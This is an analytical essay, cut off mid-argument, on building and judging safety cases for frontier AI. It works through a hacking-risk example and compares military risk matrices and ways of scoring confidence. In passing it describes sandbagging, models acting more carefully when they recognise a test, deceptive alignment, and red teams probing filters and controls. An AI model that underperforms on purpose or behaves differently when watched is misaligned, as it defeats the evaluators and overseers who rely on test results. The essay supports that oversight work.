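The template can be adapted to H1 as a chain of five claims:

- **Objective:** Releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of break-ins by unskilled people.
- **Risk model:** The easiest way for the model to create that risk is to help a person with no technical training find and exploit flaws in a company's network as well as a junior security worker could.
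- **Proxy tasks:** If the model cannot raise that person to the junior worker's level on two sets of practice exercises, it cannot do so in a real network.
- **Test results:** The model did not raise novices to that level.
- **Elicitation:** The testers drew out the model's full relevant ability.

If the last four claims are true, the objective follows. Each needs its own support.

A risk model in this template combines an attacker, a method and a target. The company can test only the combinations that demand the least skill from the model, on the reasoning that a model too weak for these attacks is also too weak for harder ones. To justify its choice, the company needs research and outside experts, and perhaps help from government because some attack methods are secret. H1 also covers other risk models. For example, an intruder could use a deceptive email to trick an employee into giving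 away a password, without exploiting any flaw in a server, so the company would need a separate risk model for such emails, with its own tests.

The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. They are easy to score because the player either finds the string or does not. One set tests how well the player can discover flaws, and the other how well they can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the company measures how many exercises people can solve without the model. Suppose that, out of 40 exercises, novices with a search engine solve 5 and junior security workers solve 20. If novices with the model solve 8, the model has helped them a little, but they still solve far fewer than the junior workers.

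Trials with people are expensive, so the company might also let the model attempt the exercises alone, using tools. This covers a route to harm that a chat-based trial would miss, because someone with technical skill could build the model into a hacking agent that outperforms a person typing questions. Under the template, independent reviewers should check the results for errors.

For elicitation, the testers have to show that the low score did not result from their failure to draw out the model's abilities. They try many prompts, give the model tools, and fine-tune it, training it further on examples of people solving similar exercises. At the most demanding standard, they continue until further effort brings little improvement. Fine-tuning also helps address sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, though Clymer and colleagues caution that researchers poorly understand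 when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. A well-funded attacker may also have better training examples than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws.

The safety case depends most on the proxy-task claim, that a model which fails the exercises would not seriously help criminals attack a real network. The company can check the scores and the testers' methods by repeating the work, but it cannot test this claim by having criminals attack real companies. It has to rely on expert opinion and on trials with volunteers, who may be less determined than criminals and work under different constraints. Clymer and colleagues point out that showing a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing it has one, which a developer can easily do by having the model perform the tasks. The company also chooses the exercises, and has a commercial reason to prefer those its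 model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater and suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

Elicitation comes next in importance. If the testers missed a better way of using the model, the score of 8 out of 40 is weak evidence of what users will achieve after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, meaning clear evidence that the model is far from the dangerous level. In the example, a novice score of 19 would pass the same test as a score of 8, but one modest improvement in scaffolding could raise users' scores past 20. AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold.

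### After inability

Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and later outgrow them, which has happened for hacking. The leading models of 2026 are too skilled at hacking for their developers to use this argument for H1, though it could still work for a smaller model.

The developer of a more capable model could switch to a control argument, accepting that the model could help an intruder but arguing that the filter, account checks and monitoring prevent it from doing so. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to show first that nobody can steal the model, since a thief could run it without the safeguards. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then looks for ways around the controls. The argument now depends most on the inference that everyone else will fail because the red team did. This is hard to defend for a popular product, because users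 may together spend far more time looking for a way past the filter than the red team did.

The objective also becomes harder to state. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their analysis because they assume that whoever set the acceptable level of risk has already considered them. This simplification is reasonable for a model that can barely hack. But a highly capable model also helps the people who defend networks, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, tells firms to weigh those benefits. A developer that relies on them should put them in the case, where a reviewer can challenge them, rather than raise the acceptable level of risk without saying so.

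Since 2024, researchers have mostly produced templates, which a developer can fill in for a particular system, and sketches, which are best guesses at how a safety case might go. Feakins and colleagues list a 2025 sketch of a control argument, an example case for safeguards against misuse, and several papers on models that deceive their developers. The AI Security Institute contributed to many of these, including *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post that surveys the sketches, some authors begin with an objective and look for ways to support it, while others begin with a safety technique and ask how much assurance it could give.

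The institute also uses safety cases to plan research. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Pfau, a member of its alignment team, describes breaking broad safety claims into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. This is a sensible use for an argument nobody can yet complete, because the unsupported claims show where work is needed, but it does not assure anyone that a model is safe. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody could yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. They did not know how to word the top-level claim, which notation to use or how to measure confidence in an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) continues work on the basic method by offering reusable templates and a classification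 of claims and evidence.

Companies have published less. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks. In 2024, Anthropic released three sketches of parts of a safety case for models at its fourth safety level. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Outsiders have since reviewed that case.

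Barrett and colleagues tried using Google DeepMind's published safety case as a component of another company's case. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. This setting raised problems that a general case would not cover. For instance, taking a misbehaving model offline does not stop code it has already written from running in robots that customers have bought. Barrett and colleagues conclude that AI developers' customers would benefit from component cases for general-purpose models, and report that developers do not currently provide them. The public record therefore includes useful parts of safety cases, but little that these customers could use in their own.

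### The objection that the case starts too late

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of this body of work. They argue that in established practice, engineers begin a safety case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired, gathering reasons and evidence at every stage. AI developers instead finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release.

They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers fire birds into engines before approving them, but that test is one step among many. The engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In their view, an AI developer who tests only a finished model has shown, at most, that those tests found no problems. They write that no other safety-critical industry would accept this as sufficient.

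A developer that starts its safety case at release also leaves out earlier decisions that could have removed a hazard. Before training, it could have filtered the data, changed the training method, or rejected a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues fault Clymer and colleagues for focusing on deployment and treating training as a separate decision that the method might later cover. They make a similar complaint about *Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, which proposes a separate case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues argue that this splits up decisions that affect one another. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, when a dangerous and opaque system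 may need a careful organisation even more.

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases partly because they are common in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this precedent no longer supports the recommendation if AI developers borrow the name and the diagrams but leave out the work that precedes them.

The objection applies more to the worked examples than to the theory behind them. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for deployment decisions, and nothing in the H1 argument above concerns how the company built the model. But Buhl and colleagues had already recommended in 2024 that developers sketch the argument during design, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, keep records as they go, and update the case after release. For example, a developer that claims its model refuses a certain share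 of harmful requests should track the actual share in public use. When AISI announced its programme in August 2024, it likewise defined a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context". Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but find it too brief.

To show what they want instead, they drew an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They support it by considering two hazardous events, but note that a real case would include more and would have to justify that the list is complete. One event is that the model gives users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. For each event, the developer has to show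 that there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

For weapons material, the proposed evidence begins with removing relevant information from the training data. It also includes training the model not to reveal what it still learns, written rules for its behaviour, identity checks on users, and monitoring of its output. Deceptive alignment is so unsettled as a hazard that the diagram offers a choice of two definitions. The evidence for this hazard includes training that makes the model's stated reasoning more faithful, examination of its internal workings for signs that it can detect when it is being tested, and oversight by another model.

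The diagram improves on the H1 argument by giving reviewers several stages to examine, so the case no longer depends almost entirely on one set of exercises. It is much less complete as an argument. The results are placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful output after data filtering, with no indication of how large X must be. Every branch depends on a judgement that something is "sufficient". A real developer would have to explain why, say, a 90% reduction was enough, and would have the same difficulty as with H1 in inferring real-world behaviour from a test.

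In reply to the objection, AI developers can reasonably say that they lack the kind of specification an engine designer has. The engine designer can specify how a fan blade must behave when a bird hits it, then design and test the blade against that requirement. Without a comparable specification, AI developers have little behaviour to argue about at the design stage. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this. They count setting detailed safety requirements among the most significant challenges for advanced AI, because the field lacks the established regulations and standards from which engineers elsewhere derive them.

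But the reply does not justify waiting until release. A developer that cannot predict a model's behaviour can still decide what to leave out of the training data, write down what it expects the omission to achieve, and check the result. These records would help with the step the H1 argument depends on most. If the developer had left out code for breaking into computers, a low score on the exercises would have a plausible explanation other than a bad test. A reviewer should be suspicious of the same score if the developer had trained the model intensively on programming and network security.

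Design choices will probably help less with H1 than with weapons, because removing all knowledge of hacking would also make the model less useful to people who repair servers. An early case for an AI model would therefore be a plan with large gaps, and tests of the finished model would still supply most of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues are right that the developer should start the case before training anyway, since some of the most effective controls are available only then.

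### Freedom of method and the burden of proof

The argument-based approach lets the developer choose how to show that a system is safe, which is valuable in a field where methods quickly go out of date. If a regulator had responded to the 2024 template by requiring every developer to pass a set of hacking exercises, the rule would now be of little use for models that are plainly good at hacking. Under a safety case regime, the developer can switch from an inability argument to a control argument without waiting for a new rule. Buhl and colleagues add that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so it is efficient to make them identify adequate safety measures. However, reviewers have to assess a different argument each time, so their judgements may be inconsistent and developers cannot be sure in advance what will pass.

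Explicit assumptions make a case easier to challenge and maintain. Goemans and colleagues mark several claims in their template as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. A reviewer who thinks of another reason can see which assumption to dispute. AISI reports that setting out the argument this way revealed many specific disagreements during feedback. If users find a way past the filter after release, staff can also use the structure to trace which claims relied on the filter and decide whether the overall conclusion still holds.

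A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Staff could complete the hazard log for H1 with a guessed probability level, but in a safety case they would have to justify that level, and without a good justification the model would not be released. Inability arguments can weaken this protection. If a reviewer accepts that a model is safe because the developer looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it, the burden shifts to whoever suspects that the model has the ability. To keep the burden on the developer, the reviewer has to ask for evidence that the tests would have found the ability if the model had it.

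## Rating risks that have no failure record

Both approaches require someone to judge the size of a risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers record that judgement as a code in the hazard log. In a safety case, the developer claims that the risk is acceptable, and a reviewer decides how much confidence the claim deserves. Engineers can draw on years of fire reports to rate a battery, but they have no such record when they rate a new model for H1, the hazard that a released model lets an unskilled person break into a company's network.

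### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

Engineers first choose a severity category. A possible mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria in the table below. The Department of Defense also sets environmental criteria, which the table leaves out.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
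| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

They then choose a probability level and read the risk level from the matrix.

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
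|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numerical ranges come from an appendix that is for guidance only. The binding text describes the levels in words, though it gives "less than one in a million" as the general meaning of "Improbable". A programme that uses numbers must document them and choose an exposure to measure them against, such as the life of one item, a flight hour or a year of service. Hales's list of the 2023 changes includes none to these tables.

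The category boundaries can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one hazard has a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss, and another has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss. Their expected losses, the probability multiplied by the cost, are $20 and $8,100. Both probabilities fall in the Remote range, but the first loss is Catastrophic and the second only Critical, so the first hazard is rated Serious and the second Medium. On a defence programme, a representative of the users must therefore agree before anyone accepts the $20 risk, but not the $8,100 one.

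A single rating can also cover an enormous range of expected losses. An even chance of losing $90,000 rates Medium, with an expected loss of $45,000. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $100,000 also rates Medium, with an expected loss of one cent.

### Cox's critique and the replies

These examples illustrate general faults that the risk analyst Cox (2008) described mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also objected that categories are a poor guide to spending money on controls, and that two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways because both the inputs and the results need subjective interpretation.

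Risk matrices perform worst when the more severe hazards on a list are also the rarer ones. In any pair, one hazard is then worse and the other more frequent, so the ranking may depend on which of them crosses a category boundary. If enough pairs resemble the $10 million and $9 million losses, an official would do better by tossing a coin, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI hazards may well follow this pattern, since models cause minor harms every day while the worst harms people fear have never happened.

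Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks rated under an older edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but each spill from the second leak is more severe, so the leak that loses less fuel gets the higher rating. The current matrix would probably rank them the same way. An analyst could avoid the error by logging the first leak as a single continuous hazard, but the rating would then depend on how the analyst worded the entry.

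Defenders of matrices reply that critics study the table apart from the people who use it. In a workshop, a matrix gets engineers and managers to discuss the same hazards on the same terms, and the discussion may be worth more than the rating. That is a good reason to use a matrix in a workshop, but a weaker one for letting the rating decide who must approve a risk.

Another defence is that expected loss is the wrong measure, because a society may reasonably fear one large disaster more than many small accidents with the same total cost. This could justify ranking a rare explosion above a common nuisance, but not the ranking in the example above, where the $10 million loss is only a ninth larger than the other and 450 times less likely.

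Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper wants to replace them with fully quantitative methods. Analysts would estimate a plausible range for each factor, run a simulation over many combinations of values from those ranges, and plot the probability that losses exceed each possible amount. This would remove the category boundaries, but analysts would still have to justify their ranges. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods do not solve the problem of overlooked factors.

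### A top category with no ceiling

The Catastrophic category begins at a single death and has no upper limit, so accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill a million belong in the same column. This can reverse the order of two risks more seriously than in the example with money. A one in 200 chance of killing one person is Occasional and rates High. A one in two million chance of killing a million people is Improbable and rates Medium. The expected number of deaths is 0.005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the matrix gives the lower rating to a risk 100 times as large.

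The designers chose this because a contractor building a power unit or a vehicle should treat any death as the worst kind of outcome, and few such products could kill a million people. For a frontier AI developer, the difference between one death and many matters a great deal. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and such an event would fall in the same category as a single fatal accident.

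A defence programme can get approval for a tailored version of the standard matrix. An AI company could likewise distinguish between severities by adding categories for 1,000 deaths, a million deaths and so on. The company would still have to choose a probability row, and for the most severe harms it has no data with which to choose between one in a thousand and one in a billion.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

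The Department of Defense faced a similar difficulty with software long before frontier AI. Engineers can measure how fast bolts wear out by observing thousands of them, but a software fault is a design mistake present in every copy from the start, and most programs are written for one application. MIL-STD-882E therefore describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data.

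Its solution is to rate how much control the software has. Engineers choose one of five software control categories:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately also belongs here.
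3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition.
4. **Influential:** the software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

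They combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index, which determines the minimum work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

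Index 5 requires no further safety work. At index 4, the programme tests the software specifically for safety. At index 3, it must test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

A low index number means that the software needs more scrutiny, not that its risk is high or unacceptable. But if the programme leaves out work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either funds the work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the High risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, which is a better default than letting an engineer guess a probability.

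Suppose a factory owner lets an AI agent manage the plant's computers, including those that control a furnace's cooling. A wrong command could kill someone. If the agent acts immediately and nothing can stop it, it is autonomous, and the index is 1. If an independent safety system has time to shut the furnace down, the agent is semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. If a person must approve each command and there are several independent protections, the index is 2 and the requirement for code analysis disappears. This gives the owner a good incentive to add protections. However, an operator who approves hundreds of commands an hour without reading them would provide little protection, even if the arrangement appeared to meet the written criteria.

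At index 1, someone has to decide what code analysis means for the agent. Engineers can read the ordinary programs around the model, such as the software that passes its commands to the plant. But the model consists of billions of numerical weights set by training and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. Verifying every line of that program would not show whether the agent will ever switch off the cooling.

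Modified condition/decision coverage, a measure of test coverage often used for the most critical software, fails for the same reason. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This works when the programmer has written decisions such as "if the temperature is high and the valve is closed, sound the alarm". A neural network makes few such decisions. Its behaviour comes from its weights, so testers might run nearly all the code with a handful of inputs and learn almost nothing about what the model will do with others.

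Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam encountered this problem in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). In their hypothetical system, two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. An image-recognition neural network takes over navigation near the recipient, and delivering to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. One of their open questions is what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developer only partly understands. They judge that doing all the required work for an AI function whose failure could be catastrophic would probably be impossible, and recommend giving such functions less autonomy.

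Research on the internal workings of neural networks may eventually substitute for code analysis. For example, an engineer might find the part of a model that represents an order to stop and check that that part affects what the agent does. For now, a programme that followed MIL-STD-882E strictly would probably have to rate the risk as High for any autonomous AI agent that could kill someone. The rating would be justified, but it would not help an official choose between a careful developer's agent and a careless one's.

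H1 exposes a different gap. The categories describe what software does to equipment but leave out what it enables a malicious person to do. If the model answers questions in a chat window and a person carries out the break-in, the model controls no hardware. An engineer who read the definitions literally could place it in the category with no safety impact, which would require no safety testing.

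### How far testing can go

A developer could try to measure the missing rate by running the model many times. Let *p* be the probability that the model fails in one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*. For large *n*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

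After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

Three million automated conversations may be affordable, but three million trials in which a novice spends a week attacking a practice network are not. The result may also be less reassuring than it seems, because a popular model handles far more requests than any test includes. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million would produce 100 failures daily.

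The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use. That is reasonable for a cut-off switch if engineers know the temperatures it will face. But malicious users do not choose their requests at random; they look for one that works, then reuse and share it. A method that would turn up once in ten million random requests may work every time for someone who has found it, and three million ordinary conversations would probably not have included it.

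If a model can recognise a test and behaves more carefully when it does, even an unlimited number of trials measures only its behaviour under test. Developers can make tests more realistic, or check whether the model's behaviour changes when they remove the signs of a test. But they then have to argue that the model had no other way to tell it was being tested, and the 3/*n* formula cannot support that argument.

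Each new version also weakens the record. A developer that retrains the model after two million failure-free trials needs a reason to believe that the old results still apply before adding them to new ones.

### Confidence in an argument

A safety case lets the developer explain these problems instead of reducing them to a code, but the reviewer still has to decide how strong the argument is. According to Feakins and colleagues, the vast majority of safety case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative, and engineers in older industries also accept qualitative arguments. A reviewer might write, "We are confident that the filter stops casual users, but not that it stops a determined criminal." An executive can understand this and act on it. But two reviewers may mean different things by "confident", and neither can show that one model is ten times safer than another.

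Some researchers have tried to make such judgements more exact by counting defeaters, or recorded doubts, and reporting how many the developer has eliminated. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, warns that this score can be high even when the claim is probably false, if nobody has thought of the most important defeater. The score also depends on how people divide their doubts. A developer that has eliminated three of four defeaters can split one of the three into ten smaller ones and report twelve out of thirteen.

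Another approach uses a Bayesian belief network. The analyst draws the claims and evidence as a network, gives each piece of evidence a probability, and specifies how the truth of each claim depends on its support. Software then calculates the probability of the top-level claim. The calculation follows the rules of probability, but most of the inputs for critical software are expert opinions. Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated the failure probability of one system. After they discussed and revised their answers, three remained doubtful and gave very high failure rates, while the other nine experts' average estimates appeared to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

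In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested whether twelve methods of making such calculations give believable answers. Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that track uncertainty separately from belief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, changed some details, and looked for implausible results. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

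Graydon and Holloway tested a Bayesian method on a safety argument that depended on engineers having found all the hazards. When they set confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis to 99.9%, the method gave 90% confidence that the system was safe. Reducing confidence in the analysis to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86%, but nobody who thinks the hazard analysis is almost certainly incomplete should be that confident in the system.

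Another counterexample involved 21 hazards. The evidence strongly suggested that engineers had failed to eliminate one of them, but the method still gave the safety claim a support score of 0.77 out of 1 because there was good evidence that the others had been eliminated. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.08, and the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable. As with the fuel leaks, the result depended on how the analyst had divided up the hazards.

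A third method scored confidence in a hazard log with a questionnaire about the independence, training records and competence of the people who produced it. Two engineers with a long history of incompetence could get a very high score if they worked separately, attended their training and had their poor record properly documented.

These counterexamples do not show how often the methods fail in ordinary use. An imperfect method might still be better than unaided judgement, but nobody had good evidence that any of these methods was. In the one experiment that Graydon and Holloway found, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments on a five-point scale. When students repeated an assessment, their answers typically changed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but note that the researchers had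 used the same students' answers to set up the method. They conclude that nobody can yet justify relying on such a number when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to an argument that a model could not seriously help with cyber-attacks. They found this hard, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. Improving arguments is probably the best use for these numbers at present. A reviewer who has to choose between 60% and 95% for a claim must think about what could make it false, though nobody should multiply the probabilities together and trust the result.

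### ALARP when harm has no ceiling

ALARP, the British test for when an operator may stop reducing risk, may seem to avoid the need for an exact probability. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a company could release the model once further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they were worth.

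But requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) does not solve the problem of infinite harm. The gain from a safety measure is the reduction in probability multiplied by the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The company would have to keep adding safeguards and could never release the model.

Putting a finite value on human extinction makes the calculation possible but still yields enormous sums. Suppose a regulator values each life at £2 million and counts only the eight billion people now alive. Extinction would then cost £16 quadrillion, and a measure that reduced its probability by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. ALARP would require the company to adopt the measure even if it cost more than that, because the company can refuse only when the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to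 the benefit. The company would also have to know whether the measure reduced the probability by one in a million or one in a billion, since the smaller reduction would be worth only £16 million.

ALARP is more useful here as a test of specific measures. The developer lists every safeguard it knows, including those competitors use, and explains why it rejected any it doesn't use. If a rival screens its training data for weapons information at modest cost, the developer has to do the same or give a good reason not to. A reviewer can judge that reason without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The list should include delaying or cancelling the release, because these are often the most effective measures.

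This version of the test can show that a developer has neglected a reasonable precaution, but not that the remaining risk is low enough. A company could adopt every known safeguard and still have a dangerous model, because those safeguards may not work well. Penny and colleagues note that British operators must also show that the risk is tolerable. For catastrophic AI risks, most of the difficulty lies in showing this, which again requires some idea of their probability.

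### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there are no failures to count, researchers can ask experts to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards that included screening orders for synthetic DNA.

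These numbers can inform a decision by showing differences in risk that a matrix can hide. They suggest that the new ability would multiply the risk by five and that safeguards could remove most of the increase. The military matrix, with a year as the exposure, would rate all three estimates High, so the ratings would not show the benefit of the safeguards.

Such forecasts also call for caution. Most of the experts surveyed expected AI models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. An expert who is wrong by five years or more about when an ability will arrive may also be wrong about its consequences. Forecasts of consequences are harder to check, because an event with a 1.5% annual probability may not happen for decades even if the estimate is right.

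Other researchers break the question into smaller parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyber-attacks that use AI. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. Experts, and language models acting as experts, estimate these factors from an AI model's scores on hacking tests. A simulation then combines the estimates into a range of possible losses, much as Krisper recommends.

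For H1, estimating each factor separately is better than choosing a single probability level. Security companies have data on how many people attempt break-ins and what the damage costs, so experts need to guess only the part that AI changes. A critic can dispute one factor without rejecting the whole estimate, and the developer can see which factor matters most.

However, combining several uncertain factors can produce a very wide range. If experts disagree by a factor of 1,000, as some did in Graydon's example, their estimates could span the entire Remote category, from one in a million to one in a thousand. Developers should report the full range, because an average would imply more precision than the experts' knowledge supports.

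### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid probabilities by setting capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. Each threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while Anthropic's AI Safety Levels set out the safeguards that such abilities call for.

Like the software control categories, these thresholds replace an unanswerable question with one engineers can investigate. Nobody knows how likely a model is to cause a disastrous cyber-attack, but testers can find out whether it can complete a particular kind of attack in a practice network. The company can also decide on its safeguards before it has a finished model and a launch date.

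Feakins and colleagues compare capability thresholds to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial control systems and cars. An engineer assesses the risk, chooses the level of protection needed, and follows the requirements for that level. In one widely used international standard for electronic safety systems, the highest level corresponds to one dangerous failure every 100 million to 1 billion hours of operation. Industry standards define these levels, whereas each AI company defines its own thresholds under voluntary commitments.

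Unlike an integrity level, an AI capability threshold doesn't specify how reliable the protection must be. It specifies when the company needs protection, and the framework may then call for "strong" safeguards without saying how often they may fail. Integrity levels have weaknesses too. Under one common rule, two independent components at one level together provide the next level up, but Graydon knew of no evidence that this holds wherever the standard applies. AI companies that borrow integrity levels should not assume that decades of use have proved them.

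Capability is also only one part of a risk. Two models may have the same hacking skill, but if one is available to 1,000 vetted security workers and the other to anyone with an email address, the second poses a much greater risk. A threshold also creates a sharp boundary, like the $10 million line in the matrix, so a model that scores just below it may not get the safeguards that a slightly better model would need. A threshold therefore works best as a trigger for further analysis rather than as the whole decision.

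### H1 rated both ways

Suppose the company expects 50 million people to use its model, which is skilled at hacking. Its staff roughly guess that, without safeguards, each user has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a serious break-in with the model's help. That would mean five break-ins a year. Each could shut down a factory at a cost of more than $10 million, so the severity is Catastrophic.

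The risk is Medium if the staff rate it per user, because it is then Improbable, but High if they rate it for all users over a year, because it is then Frequent. MIL-STD-882E describes its probability levels for both an individual item and a whole fleet, and says that programmes should define the fleet's size. The company should use the figure for all users, since the public will experience all the break-ins. An executive who sees only "Medium" would not know that the staff had rated the risk per user.

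The company now adds a filter that blocks 99.9% of the harmful requests and reduces break-ins in proportion. The expected number falls from five a year to one every 200 years, which is Occasional. The risk level is still High despite this thousandfold reduction, though the full risk code in the log would include the change from Frequent to Occasional.

In a safety case, the company would have to support the 99.9% figure. Suppose a red team makes 5,000 attempts to get past the filter and fails every time. By the 3/*n* rule, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of similar attempts would succeed. If criminals make 100,000 attempts, as many as 60 could still get through, even if the criminals are no more skilled or persistent than the red team. If a criminal publishes a working method, the estimate no longer applies.

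The company could reasonably claim high confidence that the filter stops casual misuse and low confidence that it stops a determined attacker for a whole year. On that evidence, a reviewer should reject the claim that the release poses no unacceptable risk of break-ins. The company could then narrow the release to verified security workers, or show that its monitors would catch a successful attacker before serious damage occurred. The matrix would have rated the same release a High risk and sent it to a senior official, without showing which change would help most.

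## Bias in safety arguments and challenge by outsiders

The company's claim about its filter failed when a reviewer compared it with the red team's results. The company's own staff might have accepted it, because they built the model, want to release it, and must explain why it is safe. Leveson thinks this arrangement is so likely to mislead that regulators should not use safety arguments to certify systems at all.

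### Leveson's argument

In slides on certifying software-intensive systems, Leveson reasons roughly as follows:

1. People can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, and can always produce evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe.
2. People look for evidence that supports the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they find in its favour. A team that sets out to prove a system safe will therefore concentrate on the evidence that it is.
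3. An argument for safety should therefore not be the basis for certifying safety.

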